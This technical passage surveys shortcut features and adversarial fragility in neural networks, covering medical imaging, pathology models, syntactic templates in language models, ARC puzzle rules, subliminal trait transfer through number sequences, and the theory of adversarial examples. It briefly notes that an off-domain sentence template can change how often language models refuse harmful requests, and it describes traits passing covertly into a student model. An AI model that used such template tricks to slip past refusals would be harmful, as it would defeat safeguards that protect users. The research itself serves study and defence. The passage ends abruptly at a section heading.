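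In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet-18 to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans, neither of which an X-ray should reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Medical Economics (2024). Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient who avoids the item higher than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

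It is unclear which features the network used. It may have relied on differences in equipment, and a co-author told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year of an X-ray. Part of the signal may also be anatomical, because a knee carries some information about age, sex and weight, which are related to what people eat and drink, though Dartmouth Health, which led the study, says the predictions have no medical basis. The experiment shows that a network can use indirect cues to predict an implausible label, but not that networks trained to diagnose knees rely on the same cues.

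The evidence on large medical models is better in pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. The colours vary with the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten public foundation models and could identify the medical centre from the embeddings more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93% to 99% accuracy in identifying the centre for all but one model.

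The models' errors suggest that this information affects diagnosis. When a classifier built on the embeddings predicted the wrong cancer, De Jong and colleagues could trace the mistake to similar-looking images of that cancer from the same centre. Photographs from the same type of camera caused similar errors in the image encoders. De Jong and colleagues also calculated an index comparing how strongly biology and the centre influence each model's embeddings. Biology had the stronger influence in only one model, Virchow2, and only slightly.

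Larger training sets seem to help but not to solve the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models trained on more data, but no model was fully robust. Accuracy still dropped between centres even with both standardised stain colours and corrected embeddings.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) still treated sensitivity to scanners and stains as a problem across the field. It points to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with tissue from more than 140 institutions. Each source code in the collection stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code determines the diagnosis. This is partly by definition, since an institution that supplied two types of cancer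 has two codes. A network can exploit the association only to the extent that slides with different codes look different for reasons other than the disease.

### Sentence templates in language models

A syntactic template is a fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate templates with subject areas. In their leading example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

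For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples of facts, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own template. They then tested the models with changed wording and with templates from other areas. These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights:

| Change to the wording | Usual template | Template from another area |
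|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same, while switching to another subject area's template roughly halved accuracy. However, nonsense sentences like the Paris one usually failed, so the leading example is not typical of this experiment. Models also almost had to use the template, because Shaib and colleagues worded every sentence as a neutral statement that two things are associated, to avoid giving away the subject area. Apart from the names themselves, the template was the main clue to the kind of answer needed. The experiment clearly shows that models learn the association between templates and subject areas, but a model that relied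 on it was not obviously making a mistake.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on judging the sentiment of short messages, using templates from a public training collection. For each message, they sorted the templates by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced words with synonyms. After the replacement, OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights was right 85% of the time with templates where it had originally answered correctly and 48% with the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 69% and 36% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no difference on this measure. But a model would probably do better on the first group even if it ignored templates, because the sorting had already picked out the wordings it could handle.

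They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the collection. They also found that adding a template from another area can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. They did not study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still rely on templates.

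### Unintended rules in abstract puzzles

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

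OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw the grids as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about another 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be about 26%. But the models' rules referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people's rules did, and to shapes and objects less often.

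One puzzle showed overlapping shapes and required the solver to find the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works in the examples because the other shapes hide some of the bottom shape's cells. It would fail if the top shape were a hollow frame, which has a low density even though nothing covers it.

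Other rules used the numbers that stood for the colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 looked for the colour with the largest number, which happened to be the right one in every example. People never saw the numbers, so they could not have used this proxy, and nobody has tested whether they would if shown them. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models also depend on the usual numbering of colours in the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

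These proxies arise differently from those in image networks, because the model finds the rule while answering, from a few examples in the prompt, and many rules fit so few examples. Its choice of rule also varies between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran a subset of the puzzles three times, only about 55% of the rules received the same classification each time. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, although the grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of cases. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, and higher scores since then would not show that models use the intended rules, because an unintended rule can also produce a correct grid.

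### Traits carried by number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the lists. The student sometimes took on the obsession, although the lists never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, and that Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B.

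Cloud and colleagues reported that the trait generally did not carry over when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the lists do not contain a hidden message about cats that any model could learn. They also proved a theorem about teachers that acquire a trait through a small training step. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject, its weights do not move away from the teacher's and generally move closer. If the starting weights are unrelated, imitating the same outputs can push the student in a direction unrelated to the trait.

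According to the 2026 follow-up, the effect comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, subliminal learning is better evidence about one training method than about neural networks in general. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the follow-up experiments used models with public weights, and the explanation may not apply to the GPT models that showed the effect most reliably.

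These number lists are proxies only in a loose sense, since they do not help the student predict any label related to cats. But like pixel traces, they affect what a network learns even though they have no meaning to people.

### Where the proxies come from and how much they matter

Most of these proxies come from how people produced the data rather than from its subject. For example, photographers use long lenses for football, hospitals buy different scanners, and puzzle designers number their colours. People overlook such proxies partly because they focus on the objects in a picture or the meaning of a sentence, and partly because they may never see the data in the form the network receives.

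The best evidence that networks use such proxies comes from experiments that changed or isolated the proxy, for example by recompressing pictures, photographing the same scene with two cameras or generating textures without objects. The evidence from pathology is less direct because it is based on which images the models confuse. Nobody has identified the proxy in the knee study.

Even the best experiments mostly show how far a proxy can mislead a network under conditions arranged for that purpose. Ramos and colleagues, for example, compressed all the pictures of one class in one way and all the others in another, which would rarely happen by chance. It is much less clear how often a proxy determines a network's answer on ordinary data, and Stojnić and colleagues describe the effect of camera and compression traces on practical tasks as an open question.

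## How small input changes exploit proxies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a different answer, even though a person would not. The pixel-total rule for the stripe images has this weakness. Networks trained on ordinary photographs have it too, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to features of the data, some to how features overlap inside the network, and some to the direction along which the network reads a feature. All three explanations rely on many small changes adding up, which a very simple classifier can demonstrate.

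### Ten thousand weak features

The example adapts a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each input has 10,000 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every feature equals 0.04 × y plus its own random noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

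The classifier averages all 10,000 features and answers with the sign of the average. Its accuracy follows in three steps:

1. Every feature contains the same signal, so the average also contains a signal of 0.04 × y.
2. Independent noise mostly cancels. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01.
3. The signal is therefore 0.04/0.01 = 4 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Noise large enough to push the average past zero occurs about 0.003% of the time, so the classifier is right about 99.997% of the time.

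Now suppose that an attacker shifts every feature by 0.08 against the label. The signal in each feature becomes 0.04y − 0.08y, or −0.04y, and so does the signal in the average. The noise in the average is still 0.01. The average is now typically 4 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier is right only about 0.003% of the time. Smaller shifts also do damage:

| Shift of every feature against the label | Correct answers |
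|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% |
| 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 2.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.003% |

A shift of 0.08 is hard to notice in any one feature, where the noise is more than twelve times larger. For the average it is eight times the noise. As with the pixel total, random shifts would mostly cancel: if each feature moved by 0.08 in a random direction, accuracy would still be about 99.997%. (Changing the classifier's weights has a different effect, which the next section works out.)

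No classifier could detect the attack from these 10,000 features, because after the shift an input labeled +1 has exactly the same statistics as a natural input labeled −1. Tsipras and colleagues also include one sturdy feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, even if an attacker can shift every feature by almost 1. But they prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on natural inputs has at most 19% accuracy under the attack, because it must rely on the weak features to do better than 95%.

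With ordinary training, the model learns to rely on the weak features because they give higher accuracy. Adversarial training computes the most harmful small change to each training input and trains on the changed input, so the model learns to rely on the sturdy feature instead. In this example, the robust model is about 5 percentage points less accurate, however much training data there is.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

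In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that real photographs contain features like these. They define a feature as any function f that maps an input to a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For labels of +1 and −1, its usefulness is the average of y × f(x). Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed each input, within a set limit, to minimize y × f(x). A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. The average in the worked example has a usefulness of 0.97, which falls to −0.97 if the attacker can shift every feature by 0.08.

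To test whether networks learn such features from photographs, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary trained network and its training pictures. They chose another class for each picture, changed the pixels very slightly until the network put the picture in that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The changed pictures looked normal to people but seemed to have the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

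In one version they chose each new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat and every cat a deer. These are the accuracies on normal test pictures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
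| Changed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but is a stronger test, because a network that learnt from the visible animals would label dogs as cats and be wrong on almost every normal picture. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the tiny changes contained a signal that also predicts the class of normal pictures, and that the network often used this signal instead of the visible shape.

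This also helps explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed to fool one network fools others too. If networks trained on similar pictures learn similar non-robust features, the same change will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learnt most from these pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

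Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the tiny changes might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. When the new classes are random, even a weak trace of a cat's visible features would help predict the label, because nothing else visible does. Goh found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker when the new classes follow a fixed rule, because the much stronger visible features of the original animal then point to the wrong answer.

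### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features, by constructing changes that fool one network but not others trained the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Ordinary adversarial changes gave accuracies of 62.0% (random classes) and 33.4% (fixed rule), close to the original pattern, while changes of Nakkiran's type gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that examples like Nakkiran's exist, and claimed only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples.

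Crawford and colleagues then measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the same input change also affected the outputs of four others with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug, meaning a flaw peculiar to one network, if the other four networks' outputs barely changed. The table uses their loosest threshold, which requires those outputs to change less than a tenth as much as they would between two natural pictures of the classes concerned. Attack size is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

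| Attack size | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks | Accuracy, sharpness-aware training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks exploit bugs, while nearly all the strong ones change features that other networks also respond to. Sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low even when the weights move slightly in the worst direction, greatly reduced the share of bugs. Manipulating the shared features took an average change of about 3 steps out of 255 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with about 13 after adversarial training.

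The measure assumes that whatever networks of the same design share comes from the data, so it would also count as a feature any weakness they might share because of the design. A separate test supports the distinction, however. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures. When Crawford and colleagues applied the same alterations to ordinary adversarial examples, 95% still fooled the network, but the network classified about 86% of the non-transferring ones correctly again.

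If small input changes fool networks mainly because the networks rely on non-robust features, removing those features from the training pictures should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each picture to contain only what an adversarially trained network responds to, then training a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the new network had 42.2% accuracy against attacks of size 3, compared with 3.7% for a normal network. Against attacks of size 8, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network adversarially trained on the original pictures.

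Some researchers have taken this gap as evidence that non-robust features are only part of the explanation. But Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks of size 8 also affected other networks trained on the rebuilt pictures, so these networks had learnt non-robust features again. They argue that features depend on how a network processes its inputs as well as on the dataset. If so, filtering the data alone cannot solve the problem.

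### Features that share directions

A network layer represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 neurons can fit at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but each feature then slightly affects the readings of the others. This does little harm on natural inputs as long as few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore small readings.

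An attacker can shift one feature's reading by slightly changing the inputs of many other features at once, because the small effects add up as they do in the averaging classifier. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions with directions of equal length. The typical overlap between two directions is then at least 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Changing a feature's own input by 0.01 changes its reading by 0.01. Changing the other 99 inputs by 0.01 each, with the right signs, can change that reading by 99 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.2.

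Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes models more vulnerable to attack, using toy models of the same size. Each model compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100 from them. There are no labels, so an attack succeeds by making the reconstruction worse. Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was zero. When features are usually zero, overlap causes less error and the model packs in more features. Across 30 models, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

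The reverse experiment used adversarial training. At a given level of sparsity, this made the models more robust and reduced the number of features they represented. Features overlapped about twice as much in ordinary models as in robust ones. The robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how the features are arranged probably matters as well as how many there are.

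In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to networks that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since activations that vary along fewer directions would probably also be easier to reconstruct. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed, so their evidence that superposition causes fragility comes only from toy models.

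*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests that direction more cleanly, though again in a small artificial task. The input consists of several groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction calculated from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

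Another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks is that the networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the input numbers varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data pushed every network towards the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The inputs were equally valid evidence for the classes in both cases, so useful features in the data cannot by themselves explain the difference.

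Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. They examined how an attack that turns a truck into a car affects the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. This shows that overlap shapes attacks on image networks, but not that removing it would stop them. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues attacked has 2,048 dimensions before its output and only ten classes to separate, yet its accuracy was less than 1% against attacks of size 8. Overlap in earlier layers might be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

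### A true feature read at a bad angle

Researchers at the University of Iowa have a third explanation, which they call feature compression. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which pointed out that a network for handwritten digits reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. All classifiers discard information, so what they keep matters more. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network keeps by comparing it with the best possible classifier for the same data.

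The main example has d hidden switches, each set to +1 or −1. Each switch has its own random vector in d-dimensional space, with length about √d. The input is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its switch's value. Only the last switch determines the label, so it is a core feature in the strictest sense.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any two inputs from different classes are at least a constant times √d apart. A classifier that finds the nearest possible input and gives its label can therefore withstand any change smaller than half that distance.

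A linear network is much less robust. The theorem assumes that its output is exactly +1 or −1, depending only on the last switch. The network must therefore ignore the directions of the other d − 1 switches, so it can respond only to the one direction at right angles to all of them. But nearly all of the last switch's direction lies in the space that the other directions span. The remaining part has an average length of about 0.8, however large d is, and a change only slightly longer than this part reverses the network's answer. With 10,000 dimensions, the switch's full direction has a length of about 100, so the network uses less than 1% of it. In general, the network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, up to a constant factor.

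Suppose two inputs from different classes are 10 units apart, with the network's boundary halfway between them. If the network classifies inputs by their position along the line joining the two, an attacker must change an input by 5 units to reach the boundary. If it uses a direction at an angle θ to that line, a change of 5 × cos θ is enough, which is about 0.5 units at 84 degrees. Both networks classify the two inputs correctly, so accuracy does not distinguish them. In a non-linear network the direction varies with the input, but a similar calculation holds approximately if the network's sensitivity changes little between the input and the boundary.

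The theorem relies on constructed data, which limits how far it applies to practical networks. The nearest-input classifier is not linear, so part of the gap arises because linear networks cannot represent it, as with the linear classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues studied. For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues obtain the 1/√d gap by assuming that the input directions the network uses are random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so most of the result follows from this assumption.

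The experiments with trained networks are small. In 12 dimensions, 20 of 50 linear networks reached perfect training accuracy, and 18 of these had learnt roughly the predicted direction. On average, the 18 needed a change 0.36 times the length of the switch's direction, compared with a predicted 0.33. Small non-linear networks were about a third as robust as the nearest-input classifier, close to 1/√12, or 0.29.

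The best possible classifier for real images is unknown, so Gao and colleagues estimated how much an image must change before a person would classify it differently. They erased part of a handwritten 7 until it looked like a 1, and used half the distance between the two images as their estimate. In five examples, changes 25% to 82% as large were enough to change the network's answer. For ImageNet, they compared four photographs of English springers with the closest photographs of Afghan hounds, and changes of only 6% to 8% of half the distance were enough. But photographs of different dogs differ mostly in pose and background, which a good classifier should ignore, so even an ideal network would be most sensitive to changes in a direction almost at right angles to that difference. The digits are therefore the better test, and they show a much smaller gap between the network and a person.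 The more cautious title of a short version of the work, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), fits this evidence better.

### Telling the explanations apart

On all three accounts, a network is far more sensitive in a few directions than its behaviour on natural inputs suggests, and an attacker exploits one of these directions by spreading a small change over many input values. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues use a different argument in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* to reach a similar conclusion, that networks whose structure makes them easy to compress can have a few highly sensitive directions.

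The accounts differ on whether a more robust classifier exists for the same data. In the 10,000-feature example, no classifier can be more robust without losing accuracy. The averaging classifier already uses the direction that separates the two classes, so its angle to that direction is zero and feature compression cannot explain its fragility. It is fragile because the classes are close together compared with the changes an attacker can make. In the switch example, the classes are far apart and a robust classifier exists, but the network uses the wrong direction. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, adding dimensions makes the network robust without changing the data.

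| Explanation | What should reduce fragility if it is right |
|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Stopping the network from using them, sometimes at a cost in accuracy |
| Superposition | Giving the network enough room to represent features separately, or fewer features to represent |
| Feature compression | Making the network read the direction that best separates the classes |

Some well-known results are less helpful for deciding between the three accounts. The experiment with wrongly labelled pictures rules out the idea that all adversarial examples are bugs, but it fits all three accounts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from adversarial changes because they contain mixtures of overlapping useful features. In the switch example, the narrow direction that the network uses predicts the label perfectly, so a new network could presumably learn from changes along it. Adversarial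 training also fits all three accounts, since it could discourage fragile features, reduce overlap or improve the angle.

No one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would change one of these causes in a full-sized network while holding the others fixed. The evidence from ordinary photographs is strongest for non-robust features, because Ilyas and colleagues intervened on real training sets and other researchers have replicated the result. That evidence shows that networks use fragile, predictive signals, but it doesn't explain why a network's use of them is so fragile. Superposition and compression may explain this fragility rather than compete with the non-robust features account. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it, and Gao and colleagues argue that a "non-robust" feature may be a compressed part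 of a robust one. If they are right, deleting such features from the data could remove information that a robust classifier needs.

### Whether the feature has to be spurious

None of the three explanations requires a spurious feature. A true feature read along a poor direction can be just as fragile as a proxy. The 10,000 weak features predict the label on every natural input, and nothing in the example makes them fail when conditions change. Gorton and Lewis's toy models have no labels, so no feature can be spuriously related to one. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, each number is real evidence for its class, and in the switch example the network reads what defines the label.

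Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with photographs give less clear evidence of proxies. The features that their networks learnt from the changed pictures work on normal test pictures from the same collection, but a proxy would work on those too. Some of these features could be traces of compression or resizing, and others could be fine textures of the animal itself. Telling them apart would require test pictures from other sources.

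A proxy makes a network easier to attack only if reversing it takes a smaller input change than reversing the core feature. This is true of the pixel total in the stripe images, but may not be true of a background that fills most of a photograph. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on large or amplified features, which generally take a bigger change to reverse. This suggests that training often favours proxies that are harder to reverse than the core feature.

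## How sensitivity to weights relates to sensitivity to inputs

The attacks described so far change the input, whereas rounding, pruning and further training change the weights. The two kinds of sensitivity are related because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. For a linear classifier on a single example, fragility to one kind of change implies fragility to the other, but this can fail badly across a whole dataset.

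### A single example

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of its score w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. We write ‖x‖ for the length of a vector x.

To bring the score to zero by changing the weights, someone has to add a vector r to w such that r·x = −w·x. A change of a given length has most effect if it lies along x, where it alters the score by ‖r‖ × ‖x‖. The shortest sufficient change therefore has length |w·x| / ‖x‖. As a fraction of the length of the weights, this is

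|w·x| / (‖w‖ ‖x‖).

The shortest change to the input that brings w·x to zero has length |w·x| / ‖w‖. Dividing this by the input's length gives |w·x| / (‖w‖ ‖x‖), the same fraction as for the weights. An example is therefore fragile to small relative changes in either the weights or the input when the two are nearly at right angles.

In the 10,000-feature classifier, all weights are equal. Only the sign of the score matters, so we can set each weight to 1, which gives the weight vector a length of 100. The features of a typical input are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the input also has a length of about 100. Its score is about 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, and dividing this by the product of the two lengths gives 400 / (100 × 100), or 4%. A 4% change to either the weights or the input is therefore enough to bring this example to the point where the answer flips. For the input, this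 is the same as the shift of 0.04 per feature that cut accuracy to 50%.

### One weight change for all examples

An attacker can choose a different input change for each example, but a weight change applies to all of them. The 4% weight change that flips one example subtracts 0.04 times that example's features from the weights. Those features are mostly noise, unrelated to the noise in any other example, so the change typically alters another example's score by only about 4 out of 400. Accuracy on the other examples stays at about 99.997%.

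No other weight change of this size does much better. For any set of weights, the signal in the score is 4 × cos θ standard deviations from zero, where θ is the angle between the new and original weights. A weight change of 8% turns the weights by less than 5 degrees, which barely changes cos θ.

| Change, relative to the original length | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worst input change of 8%, new for each example | 0.003% |
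| Worst shared weight change of 8% | 99.997% |
| Worst shared weight change of 50% | 99.97% |
| Random weight noise of 100% | 99.8% |
| Random weight noise of 300% | 90% |

Adding random noise as large as the weights gives each weight an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. These errors nearly cancel in the sum of the weights, so the signal in the score stays at about 400. The noise in the score grows from 100 to about 141 because the weight vector is longer by a factor of √2. The signal is now 2.8 standard deviations from zero instead of 4, so the answer is still right 99.8% of the time.

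To remove the signal for all examples at once, the weights would have to add up to zero. The smallest change that achieves this sets every weight to zero, a change of 100%. An input attack needs a much smaller relative change because the signal makes up only 4% of an input's length, whereas the weights lie entirely along the signal's direction.

### Small differences between large terms

Other classifiers are also sensitive to small changes in their weights. Suppose the score is 50u − 49v, where u and v are two input features. If both equal 1, the score is 1. Cutting the first weight by 2%, from 50 to 49, reduces the score to 0.

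The change has the same effect on every example with these values. Suppose that all examples of one class have u = v = 1, and all examples of the other have u = 0.96 and v = 1, which gives a score of −1. Cutting the first weight by 3% then makes the classifier wrong on every example of the first class. Random errors in the weights also cause mistakes here, because two errors are too few to average out. With independent errors of about 2% in each weight, the score of the first class becomes negative about a quarter of the time.

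Unlike the first classifier's inputs, the second's all share a large component (u and v are both close to 1), which the weights almost cancel. A slight change to the weights disrupts this cancellation for every example. The pixel-total rule for the stripe images is a milder case, which is why it still works when its weights have random errors of 10% but fails when all of them are cut by 10%.

A proxy is sensitive to small weight changes if the network computes it as a small difference between large quantities that are present in most examples. A proxy that adds up many weak, independent cues is sensitive to deliberately chosen input changes but still works after large weight changes. A proxy based on a single strong cue with a large weight can be robust to both. A feature's sensitivity to either kind of change does not depend on whether it is spurious.

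For a linear score, an example that is sensitive to small weight changes is also sensitive to small input changes. If a shared weight change of 2% flips an example, the fraction calculated above is at most 2% for that example, so some input change of at most 2% also flips it. The reverse does not hold, as the averaging classifier shows.

A related balance appears in real networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found the images whose loss changed most from one training step to the next. Many of these formed opposing groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. Early in training, the network lacks the features to tell a bird from a plane, but it can detect sky, so it uses sky as a proxy for planes. Strengthening this link lowers the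 loss on the planes and raises it on the other images with sky, so training settles where the two effects balance.

Because sky produces a strong signal, moving the weights slightly along this direction changes the network's output a lot. Rosenfeld and Risteski observed the losses on the two groups rising and falling in turn, with growing swings. At first this barely affected the average loss, since most pictures contain no such sky. These observations link a recognisable proxy to a sensitive direction in the weights. However, some opposing groups involved relevant features, such as the wheels and headlights that cars and trucks share. The experiments followed networks during training and did not test how finished networks respond to weight changes.

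### How layers multiply a change

A deep network multiplies by weights many times in succession. In *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) start with the simplest case, f(x) = a × b × x. If a and b each grow by 10%, the output grows by 1.1 × 1.1 − 1, or 21%. With 16 such factors, it grows by about 360%. For real networks, they prove a bound of the same form. To compute it, they add one to the relative change in each layer, multiply the results across layers, and multiply that product by another factor that also grows with depth.

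In a test on networks that classify handwritten digits, each layer's weights were changed along its gradient by the same relative amount. The loss rose almost exponentially with the size of the change in a 16-layer network, but much more mildly in a 2-layer one.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the effect on the margin, the gap between the scores of two classes. The bound follows an error through the network. With invented numbers for a three-layer network, it works like this:

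1. Each first-layer weight changes by at most 0.001, and the absolute values of the inputs add up to 100. Each first-layer neuron then changes by at most 0.1.
2. The absolute weights leading into any second-layer neuron add up to at most 5, so each of these neurons changes by at most 0.5.
3. In the last layer, the absolute differences between the two classes' weights add up to 4. The margin changes by at most 2.

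If the margin was more than 2, the network still ranks the two classes in the same order. Another layer like the second would raise the bound to 10. When all the layers change, the bound sums an error of this kind for each layer, and changes in earlier layers can enlarge the errors in later ones. Tsai and colleagues conclude that deep networks can be guaranteed to withstand only small weight changes.

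A network reaches these worst-case limits only if the errors in all its neurons add up in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, as they do in the averaging classifier. An input change passes through the same multiplications as a weight change, so the bounds don't show that depth makes weights more of a problem than inputs. But an input change enters only at the first layer, whereas a change to all the weights adds a new error at every layer.

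### Translating one kind of change into the other

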